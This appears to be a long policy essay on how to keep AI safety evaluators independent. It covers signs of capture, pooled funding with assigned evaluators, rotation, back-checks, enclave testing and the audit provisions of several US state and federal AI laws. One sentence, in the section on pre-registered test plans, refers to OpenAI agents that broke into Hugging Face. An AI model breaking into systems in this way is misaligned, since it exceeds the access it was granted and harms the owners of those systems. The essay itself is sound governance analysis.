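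Departures can also reveal disagreement that no longer appears in the minutes. *Trump Administration Attacks on Science* (2025), a report by the Democratic minority of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that a leading NIH researcher resigned after the administration suppressed findings on ultra-processed foods. Four of the 82 researchers in Kempner's survey also reported changing jobs because of the controversy. But many people leave AI testing institutes because companies pay much better. Departures would be stronger evidence if the staff who had written the harshest reports left at a higher rate than equally employable colleagues.

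Disagreement between separate evaluators is also useful because unanimous evidence can become less convincing as it accumulates. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this mathematically. In one of its examples, witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up so badly that 90% of witnesses will pick the suspect, guilty or not.

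If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent at the start, three witnesses who all pick him raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. If ten out of ten witnesses pick him, the probability falls to about 59%. Honest witnesses are so unreliable that ten of them would almost never agree, so their agreement makes a faulty line-up a serious possibility.

AI evaluators could have a similar hidden fault if they all rely on the same misleading data or all fear the same company. If they all reach the same comfortable conclusion on a hard question, such as whether a model would behave well without supervision, a reader should ask what they have in common. Agreement on an easy question, such as whether a model can write working code, isn't suspicious. Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the evaluators is independent, because they may just be using tests of different quality.

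### Who could keep the record

A testing body is best placed to record its own votes, contacts and abandoned proposals, but it may stop when those records would start to show signs of capture. Outsiders can keep copies of whatever it publishes. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) wrote *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which monitors US government websites. They are plainly hostile to the administration, as are the Democrats behind the Senate report. A dated copy of a deleted page is still good evidence, whoever saved it. The larger risk is that partisan record-keepers will save only the changes that help their side.

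ProMarket suggests that a widely accepted index of capture might make officials think harder about industry's influence on them, but warns that too few qualified auditors could apply it without bias. It would probably help if two groups with different politics chose the warning signs in advance and checked every comparable body for them, including those nobody suspected. University researchers could do this for AI testers at modest cost because there are so few testers.

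Outsiders can't copy records they never see, however, such as the AI testing documents that the White House has withheld, according to The Information. Records released later may also change how a case should be classified. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* described documents about research grants canceled in 2025. The documents showed that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had initiated terminations, and suggested that the White House had also flagged grants to cut. An observer who had attributed the cancellations to the National Science Foundation's own eagerness would have had to withdraw the charge. A good record should therefore separate what happened from guesses about why.

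### The cost of false alarms

In the invented example, a government that closed every body showing one sign would close 180 sound bodies along with 60 captured ones. If it waited for two signs, it would close 36 sound bodies and 36 captured ones, and leave 64 captured bodies open. No threshold avoids both errors, so one sign should lead to a question or a back-check, and closure should require evidence of a cause.

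Carpenter and Moss complain that people who casually allege capture often want to abandon an agency when they could reform it. They compare the evidence behind such allegations to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would give the police good reason to question the son but would not by itself justify a conviction. Oversight can also fail for reasons other than capture, and The Regulatory Review mentions laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence. Replacing an incompetent evaluator's staff with more independent people won't help if they are no better at testing models.

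A false accusation of bias could do lasting damage to a sound AI institute. Companies might use it as an excuse to withdraw access to their models, and officials might ignore an accurate warning from the institute. Its staff could also overcorrect, which would make their findings less reliable than before. Testers accused of being soft on a company may exaggerate the dangers of its next model to prove their independence, and testers accused of alarmism may understate them.

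## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Safeguards against dependence on a company mostly change who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and who can check its work afterwards. Other industries have tried most of them. Researchers know much less about protecting evaluators from government influence or a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts of interest among the problems that still need study.

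### Paying without choosing

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluator. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign one to each job and pay it. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick the replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

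MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing research institute AVERI, has suggested a similar rule, that "auditees can pay but not select".

The best evidence for this design is the Gujarat experiment, where central payment and random assignment were part of the package that made auditors more truthful. The American precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support only part of the design. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of public companies, is funded by compulsory fees, and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action. This shows that compulsory fees can support an overseer, but it isn't evidence that assigning auditors works, because each company still chooses and pays its own.

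Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. They can't take a drug to a more lenient reviewer, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry each time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the paper's data. If the finding is right, companies can influence how a reviewer works without influencing any single decision. A fund for AI oversight would be safer if its fees didn't expire.

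A voluntary fund gives even less protection. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on the company for top-ups.

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure matches CAISSI's annual allocation. A fund that also assigned evaluators and settled disputes would probably cost more to run, though companies would pay for it.

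### Dependence on the assigner

Central assignment makes evaluators less dependent on companies and more dependent on whoever controls the administrator. Under the client-pays model, an evaluator that loses one company's business can look for another client. If a single fund assigned all the work, its administrator could put an evaluator out of business by passing it over. The administrator wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because evaluators would notice who kept getting work.

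Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and IVOs out of the administrator's governance. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules would oversee assignments, and a publicly accountable body would approve the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

The PCAOB's history shows a weakness in this arrangement. The SEC also appoints the PCAOB's board, and the president chooses the SEC's chair. In June 2021, a few months after a change of president, the SEC removed the board's chair, William Duhnke. His successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, after another change of president, at the request of the new SEC chair. Neither departure shows that inspections became biased, and an elected government may reasonably want its own leaders. But an AI evaluator under a similar system would know that an election could change who assigned its work.

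Choosing evaluators by lot would leave less room for favouritism. The administrator could first decide which evaluators were competent for a job and then choose among them at random. The draw would sometimes pass over the best team, and officials could still keep a critical evaluator off the list of competent ones.

Kalkar and colleagues say the body that draws up this list doesn't have to belong to the government, and they give the example of ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees. A private body would be harder for a minister to control, but AI companies employ many of the experts it would need, so it might be easier for the industry to influence.

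### Rotation and second checks

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can work with the same company. The best evidence comes from China, where the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after a fixed number of years. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The new partner had no history with the client, and the departing one probably took more care because a successor would soon read the files.

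Rotating evaluators is harder in AI, where an evaluator may need months to understand how a company works and few organisations could take over. A company could keep the same evaluating organisation but accept a new lead evaluator every few years. This would preserve more knowledge, but the new lead evaluator might hesitate to contradict a colleague.

Kalkar and colleagues propose back-checks, which don't require anyone to leave. The oversight body would review a random selection of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. Even the possibility of a review seems to affect how auditors work. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of them in countries that blocked the PCAOB's inspectors. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn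 that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

Back-checks fail if auditors know where the inspectors will look. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through former PCAOB staff it had hired. KPMG reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI overseer would face a similar risk because evaluators and inspectors would come from the same small pool of experts.

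Many AI safety judgements have no correct answer that a second team can measure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which slip test samples into examiners' ordinary work. An overseer could plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators report it. This would also catch incompetence and carelessness. But an evaluator that is lenient towards a powerful company might be strict with a model it didn't recognise, so the test model would have to look like the company's.

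### Selling advice and changing jobs

An evaluator that also sells advice to the company it checks has more to lose from a harsh report and may have to judge its own recommendations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs.

Research is mixed on whether selling other services to audit clients biases auditors. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more of these services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such purchases and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Banning AI evaluators from selling other services to the companies they evaluate is still sensible because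 it costs little. Companies can buy advice from another firm, although a small evaluator may lose income it needs.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has checked. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for moves in both directions. The best evidence for them is the finding that some credit analysts inflated a future employer's rating before they left. Other research on job moves is mixed. A long wait could also discourage good people from becoming evaluators, especially if AI companies pay much more. Paying people during the wait would reduce this problem but would require funding.

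A ban on job talks during an evaluation is much less burdensome than a one-year wait before taking a job with the company, because an evaluator can tell an interested company to call back after the report is out. But the ban doesn't stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of such a call.

### Access and the right to publish

Auditors need access as well as independence, because even an impartial auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can reach the wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues, who define four AI Assurance Levels, therefore want auditors to state which level each audit reaches. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

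Readers could use a stated level to judge how far an audit depended on the company. The level could also mislead them, because a careless auditor and a careful one might both claim level 2. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

A company can also gain from withholding evidence if that leaves the evaluator with nothing bad to report. Kalkar and colleagues propose to prevent this by making "insufficient evidence" a formal result. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and the final report would separate what passed and failed from what the evaluator couldn't assess.

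A right to publish protects a finding after the evaluator has made it. The evaluator writes the conclusions, and the company may delete only certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. Each deletion goes into a log with a reason. METR's reports show that an evaluator with such terms can criticise its host, but also that a company can remove most of the supporting evidence under a reasonable-sounding exception. Somebody outside the company should therefore be able to read the full text and overrule a deletion. The company or the government might influence that reviewer too, and each extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

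### Testing without showing the questions

In August 2026, AVERI and Google published the results of a pilot in which neither side showed the other its confidential information. Evaluators usually test a model through the company's service, so the company can read their questions and could train its next model to answer them. Companies could instead give evaluators the model itself, but they almost never do.

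The pilot used an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator can't read. MINT Lab describes the steps:

- AVERI and Google agreed on the code that the enclave would run.
- The hardware produced a signed statement of what code was running, so that neither side could substitute something else.
- Google's model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into the enclave.
- AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then sent Google a confidential report.

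The first test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content.

The pilot showed that the method can work, but it still required trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what was running. The model fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. AVERI and Google published no safety score for the model.

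Such testing could reduce one kind of self-coordination, in which an evaluator might leave out questions that it expects to annoy the company. The evaluator has less reason to do so if the company never sees the questions. But AVERI still knew whose model it was grading, unlike doctors in a double-blind drug trial, who don't know which patients received the drug. Evaluators could also reduce favouritism in grading by mixing answers from several companies' models and removing the names. This would work for short answers, but it would be much harder for a review of a company's security or management, because the grader would recognise the company at once.

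### Legal mandates and fixed terms

A government can get rid of its own testing body more easily than an evaluator that a company pays. A statute can define what the body must test and publish, and a fixed term can make its director harder to dismiss. CAISSI had neither protection when the White House removed its director after four days and officials stopped its reports. If the law had required CAISSI to publish, officials would at least have had to change the law, find an exception or openly break it.

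A fixed term does not always protect an official from dismissal. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves for four years, but in August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer less than two years into her term, hours after a weak jobs report. He said, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged. The law did not prevent this. Stronger legal limits on dismissal might, though presidents have challenged the constitutionality of such limits.

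A term that strongly protects the director from removal may leave voters stuck with a bad one. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the director's findings but let ministers set the budget and priorities. Ministers could still cut the budget to punish the director for an unwelcome finding, so Congress or parliament would need to watch for cuts that follow such findings.

### Promising in advance what to publish

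The jobs report that led to McEntarfer's dismissal still came out because the bureau publishes on dates it announces well in advance. If a report is due on Friday and doesn't appear, journalists will ask why. An AI institute could similarly promise to publish certain results within 30 days of every major model's release. An evaluator that avoided an awkward subject would then leave a visible gap. Fixed calendar dates would work less well because leading companies release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

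Medical research provides stronger evidence for advance commitments. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. In 2000, researchers began registering in advance which outcome they would measure. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had probably been choosing the most flattering outcome after seeing the data, though treatments and trial methods also changed.

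Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing and to explain any later changes. Publishing the plan would also show what the company had ruled out. When outside investigators studied the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. MINT Lab learned this from the published review. If the scope had been public at the start, critics could have objected while the investigators were still working.

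Advance commitments have two main drawbacks. They can make it harder for testers to follow up unexpected findings, and publishing on schedule could reveal a dangerous weakness before the company has fixed it. A rule could allow a short, explained delay for security, but an institute that wants to please the government could stretch the delay.

### Secret ballots and signed dissents

Secret ballots help when members disagree in private but are afraid to say so. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had endorsed Lysenko's biology in 1948, still elected its members by secret ballot. In June 1964 the party supported Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Lysenko, for full membership. The physicist Andrei Sakharov and others spoke against him, and the members rejected him by a large majority, even though the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, still supported Lysenko. Conditions had also changed since 1948,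 because the mass terror had ended and the state badly needed its physicists.

An AI institute's committee could vote by secret ballot on whether the evidence supports a report's conclusion and publish the totals. But a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. Secrecy also protects a member who votes to please a company, and readers don't learn why anyone disagreed.

Signed dissents explain why members disagree but expose the people who write them. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that members may speak less freely when they know the public will eventually read what they said. A reasonable combination would be a secret vote with optional dissents, signed or unsigned. None of this helps if everyone on the committee shares a mistaken belief, so its members should come from different fields and employers.

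### Evaluators and funders with different interests

Having evaluators in several countries makes it harder for one government to control every result. The British institute's tests of a Chinese model, for example, gave outsiders a partial check on CAISI's. A government could still block foreign access to a domestic model, and allied governments may want the same answer. Testing inside an enclave could make foreign evaluations easier to accept, because the model would not have to leave the company's computers. Duplicate testing takes money and expert time, which are both scarce.

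Mixed funding follows the same logic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees choose and review its research, so that neither funder does. The EPA had relied on two studies linking fine-particle pollution to early death when it set new air-quality limits, and industry groups had attacked the studies. The institute reanalysed them in 2000 and broadly confirmed the link.

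That result displeased one funder and pleased the other, which probably made it easier to publish. Mixed funding may do little to protect an evaluator when its funders agree, as when a government and an AI company both want a national product to succeed.

### Agreements to defend one another

Evaluators could agree in advance to support any evaluator that loses access or funding because of an honest finding, for example by paying its legal costs or refusing to replace it. The Norwegian teachers and Dutch doctors are the best evidence that preparing together helps, though evaluators have much less leverage than those teachers and doctors had.

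An American attempt shows how hard it is to turn sympathy into a commitment. In March 2025 the Rutgers University senate proposed that the universities of the Big Ten, a sports conference, share money and lawyers if the government attacked any one of them. Faculty bodies at several other universities endorsed the idea, but they could not commit their universities' money, and most university leaders did not commit it either.

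An agreement among evaluators would need clear terms, or its members might defend an evaluator that a company had dropped for poor work. Competitors that jointly refuse to work for a customer may also break antitrust law. Sharing legal costs and publishing a joint statement would be safer, but would put less pressure on the company.

### Protection for whistleblowers

People inside an organisation often know that something is wrong before outsiders do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees had revealed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where the law often lets them keep part of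 the money the government recovers. Payment seems to help, though it may also encourage weak claims.

Whistleblower protection works less well against self-coordination, because often nobody has broken a rule. An employee who sees a manager soften a conclusion has no fraud to report. A law could protect employees who report that an evaluator changed a finding without recording new evidence or a technical reason. Evaluators would then have to keep their drafts, and ordinary editing would create more paperwork.

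### What the laws contain

Three states have major safety laws for advanced AI (California, Illinois and New York), and only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the Act and its own published safety framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

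The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer advice. The developer must publish the report within 30 days and explain any deletions. The copy it sends to state officials can have the same deletions.

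California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which IVOs assess AI companies. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write rules for designating IVOs. IVOs may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but must report yearly on changes in their funding that affect their independence. The agency can suspend an IVO over conflicts of interest. The final text omits a separate commission on AI standards and safety, which was part of an earlier version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The agency answers to the governor, so a governor could influence which IVOs it designates.

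A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to a CalMatters summary, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or retaliate against staff who blow the whistle. An earlier version, summarised by Plural, went further and required a 12-month wait in both directions.

Connecticut's HB 5222 created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies can take part voluntarily and use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to want a lenient evaluator. The state sets the standards and approves the evaluators, so IVOs also have a reason to consider what officials want.

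The broadest proposal is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess them at least every six months. The IVO would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see a bad report first and press for changes. Commerce could also order a repeat assessment to check a finding, and could review deletions that looked too broad.

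The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill because it uses private expertise and lets Commerce set the licensing criteria. But this would also make the IVOs dependent on Commerce. An official appointed by the commerce secretary would license them, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack "acceptable" protection against catastrophe. The bill defines protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is partly a political judgement, so an IVO could lose its licence because officials weighed the benefits differently. An IVO that had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy could keep its licence, which gives IVOs a reason to warn too often.

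The bill would let the government restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through a formal order, and a final order would need written reasons. This would make informal pressure on developers easier to challenge, but evaluators would get no similar protection. The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a part on whistleblower protection that the July bill lacks.

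| Law or bill | Main protections | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audit; no pay by result; explained deletions; protection for developers' whistleblowers | Central assignment; rotation; cooling-off; back-checks |
| California SB 813 | Designation that the state can suspend; no pay by result; yearly disclosure of funding changes | Any duty to hire an IVO; central assignment; rotation |
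| California AB 1405 | No job talks during an audit; protection for auditors' whistleblowers; removal from the register | Any duty to have an audit; possibly the earlier 12-month wait |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | State approval of IVOs; state-set standards | Any duty to take part |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Compulsory assessment; reports sent to both sides at once; repeat assessments; review of deletions | Central assignment; rotation; whistleblower protection; a fixed term for the licensing official |

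All four that deal with payment or hiring leave the choice of evaluator to the company. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, so it would probably override the Illinois audit. California's voluntary system might survive because it doesn't require developers to do anything. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, but not on whether they are independent of the Commerce Department.

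### One evaluator under two designs

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons often fail when someone writes in Portuguese. The company plans to release the model in two weeks.

Under the first design, which resembles the Illinois law, the company chose the evaluator and will decide whether to hire it again. The contract is to check whether the company followed its own safety framework, which requires tests only in English. The evaluator can truthfully report that the company complied. Including the Portuguese result would go beyond the contract and annoy the client, and if the evaluator leaves it out, nobody else is likely to find out.

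Suppose again that q = 0.5, L = 10, r = 0.1, F = 20 and H = 2 in the reporting inequality, qL < rF + H. The expected loss from reporting is 5, which exceeds the 4 on the right side, so the evaluator leaves the result out.

Under the second design, a fund administrator chose the evaluator by lot from a list of qualified candidates. The test plan, which the evaluator filed before starting, includes Portuguese. The report goes to the company and the oversight body at the same time, and another team will repeat one evaluation in five. We assume that L falls to 2, because the company can still be unfriendly but can't take away the next job, and that r rises to 0.3 because of the repeat tests. The expected loss is now 1, compared with 8, and the evaluator reports the failure.

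Now suppose the government has restricted a model as a danger to national security, and the evaluator's tests produce a finding unwelcome to the government: the model is no more capable than others already on sale. Under the first design, the evaluator could publish this because its client, the company, would be pleased with the result. Readers would have good reason to wonder whether the evaluator was only trying to please the company, but they would at least see the evidence.

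Under the second design, the minister who ordered the restriction also appoints the fund administrator. The evaluator could lose all its future work instead of one client, so let L be 100. The same administrator chooses the team that repeats the tests, which makes exposure less likely, so set r back to 0.1. The right-hand side is then 4, and the evaluator stays silent if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 4%. The Portuguese result was published under this design, but this one probably wouldn't be, even if the minister never contacted anybody.

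If a second, independent funder could provide half the evaluator's work, L would fall to 50. If a foreign institute could test the same model, r might return to 0.3. With both changes, the evaluator would report unless it put the chance of retaliation above 16%, four times the threshold without them. A fixed term for the administrator could also lower the chance of retaliation.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the evaluator understands what it has found. An evaluator that admires the company might sincerely believe that the Portuguese failures are only a translation problem and dismiss them. Money and job security wouldn't correct that mistake, but a test plan that defines failure in advance might, as might graders who don't know whose model they are judging.
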